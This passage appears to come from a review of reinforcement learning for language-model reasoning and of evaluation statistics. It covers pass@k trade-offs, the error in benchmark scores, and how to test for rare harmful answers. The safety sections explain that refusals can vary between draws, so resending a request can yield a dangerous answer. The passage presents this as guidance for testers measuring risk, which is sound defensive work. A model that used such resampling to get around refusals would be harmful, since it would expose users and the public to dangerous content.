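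They argue that one success in eight training attempts is enough to treat a problem as solved. A true success rate of 1/8 makes pass@256 practically 100 per cent, but one success in eight attempts doesn't establish that rate. A problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92 per cent. The argument holds for most such problems, but not all.

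When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult benchmarks. Since all eight answers to each problem were wrong, the training could only make the sampled mistakes less probable. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much a higher success rate would still raise its pass@k.

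| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

BBG lowers pass@1 by one or two points but raises pass@256. The seemingly large gain on AIME amounts to a few problems, since the competition has only 30 and the three pass@256 scores represent 16, 14 and 19 solved.

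In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain. Across five models, their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But before each of three rounds of reward training, they gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond its limit. The result therefore shows that a little teaching can extend what a model solves, not that reward alone can. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

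#### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) claims to settle the dispute with a theorem. In the theorem's model, a policy divides its probability among several strategies in the same proportions for every problem. Training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any shift that raises pass@1 must make some problem harder for the policy to solve.

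For example, suppose strategy A solves 60 per cent of problems and strategy B solves the other 40 per cent. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@2 of 75 per cent. Using A 90 per cent of the time raises pass@1 to 58 per cent but lowers pass@2 to 67 per cent.

The mathematics is sound for that model, but it does not establish that reward training cannot extend what a language model solves. A real language model can choose its strategy after reading the problem. If it learned to use A and B where each works, it would solve every problem on the first attempt. Liu also proves that the crossover disappears when training adjusts each problem's probabilities independently. The mathematical model also keeps each strategy's success rate fixed, which rules out by assumption that training could improve a strategy or produce a new one.

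The evidence suggests that ordinary pass/fail training often makes a model unable to solve some problems that it could once solve with many attempts. The number of problems lost depends on how long the training lasts and which problems it emphasizes, so the loss looks more like a fault in common training recipes than a limit of reward training itself. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

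### How many draws a fair comparison needs

A benchmark score has two sources of random error. The test uses a limited set of questions, and the model's answers to them vary. With N questions and K independent draws per question, the standard error of the average score is

√( ( V + A/K ) / N )

V is the variance of the true success rates across questions, and A is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a question's true success rate. More questions reduce both the V and A terms, while more draws per question reduce only the A term.

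Suppose a model's success rate is 0.9 on half of a benchmark's 500 questions and 0.5 on the rest. Then V is 0.04 and A is 0.17. A tester comparing this model with a similar one on the same questions should take the difference on each question before averaging, so that questions that are hard for both models add no error. The last column of the table assumes the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.1.

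| Draws per question | Standard error of one model's score | 95 per cent margin for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | ±5.2 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | ±1.8 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | ±1.0 points |

Ten draws are enough to detect a 2-point difference here, but with one draw the difference could easily be reversed. Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 100 hardly improves the estimate of a single model's score, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. On a test with only 30 questions and the same spread of success rates, the standard error would be at least 3.7 points no matter how many draws the tester took.

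Greedy decoding removes the error from sampling outputs but not the error from the choice of questions, so its score can look exact when it isn't. A single greedy score with no error bar doesn't show whether a 2-point lead would hold on a new set of questions.

Repeated runs can also reveal problems in the test itself. HumanEval has 164 questions, so if draws on different questions are independent, chance alone can give a model's score a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points. Song and colleagues report standard deviations of 4.1 to 4.9 points for four of their seven models. Something else must have varied between those runs, such as the software settings or the scoring, and error bars based only on independent draws would have been too narrow.

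A precise estimate of pass@k needs more than k draws. With exactly 256 draws per question, a pass@256 estimate scores each question either 0 or 1. With 1,024 draws, a question with two correct answers scores about 0.44, one with four 0.68, and one with six 0.82. The extra draws matter most for questions the model rarely solves, and those questions determine where two pass@k curves cross.

A comparison of products should also run each model at the settings its provider gives users. Testing two models at the same temperature is simple, but it can favor the one that suits that temperature. A fairer test of their potential would use the best temperature for each, chosen on questions outside the test.

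### Rare harmful answers

Safety tests need many draws because a rare failure can still affect many people. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001, it may never do so under greedy decoding, but a million sampled replies will contain about 1,000 harmful ones. A test of 100 draws would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. If the probability were 0.01, the same test would have about a 63 per cent chance.

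If n independent draws contain no harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred draws with no harmful answer are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per cent, or 30,000 in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such draws, and below one in a million takes about three million.

These limits apply only to the kinds of prompts in the test. An average rate of 0.001 could mean that every prompt carries that risk, or that one prompt in a thousand produces a harmful answer every time. Greedy decoding would miss the risk in the first case but would find it in the second if the test included one of those prompts. With a fixed number of draws, testers can estimate the average rate better by using many different prompts once each, but they have to repeat prompts to find out which ones give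 unstable results.

#### Refusals that change between draws

A model that refuses a request on one draw may answer it on the next. If a model refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time, a single draw will usually make it look safe, but a user who sends the request ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Joshi and colleagues report that tests with one fixed answer systematically underestimate such risks, and that some dangerous replies appeared only when they used many draws and varied the prompts.

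An average refusal rate doesn't reveal this instability. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested with ordinary prompts refused 98.2 per cent of harmful requests. If every request had the same 1.8 per cent chance of an answer on each attempt, ten attempts at a request would produce at least one answer about 17 per cent of the time. If the models always answered 1.8 per cent of the requests and always refused the rest, repeating a refused request would never produce an answer. A useful report would therefore include both the average and the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer in a stated number of draws.

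Greedy decoding can also overstate a risk. If a harmful reply is only slightly more probable than a refusal, the model gives the harmful reply every time under greedy decoding. Under sampling it refuses almost half the time, though a user who keeps asking will soon get the harmful reply. If even one such reply is unacceptable, neither method makes the model safe, and the developer has to make the reply less probable or block it with a separate filter.

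#### Estimating risks too rare to observe

A developer may need to estimate how a model will behave over millions of prompts after testing only thousands. One way is to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, measure how quickly that probability rises among the worst prompts, and extrapolate to the larger number.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 0.00001, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.0001. If the pattern continues, one in 10,000 will have a risk above 0.001 and one in a million will have a risk above 0.1. Prompts with a risk above 0.0001 would then account for about 60 per cent of all harmful answers, but a test with 1,000 prompts would include only about one such prompt.

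Counting harmful draws is too slow for risks this small. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the probability of a specific harmful text in one pass through the model, instead of taking perhaps a million draws. But the result covers only that wording, and there may be thousands of other ways to give the same harmful information.

The forecast also assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test. People who deliberately look for failures will find the worst prompts sooner than ordinary users would, and a new kind of request might not follow the pattern at all. A developer can check the method by using a sample of 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000, then running all 10,000. If that forecast is accurate, a forecast for 100,000 prompts becomes more believable, but one for a billion would still depend mostly on the assumption that the pattern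 continues.

The temperature and the top-p cutoff affect how often unlikely harmful tokens appear, so a greedy safety test doesn't measure how a model behaves when users sample from it. Customers cannot set the temperature to zero on the newest Claude models, so outside testers have to use repeated draws.
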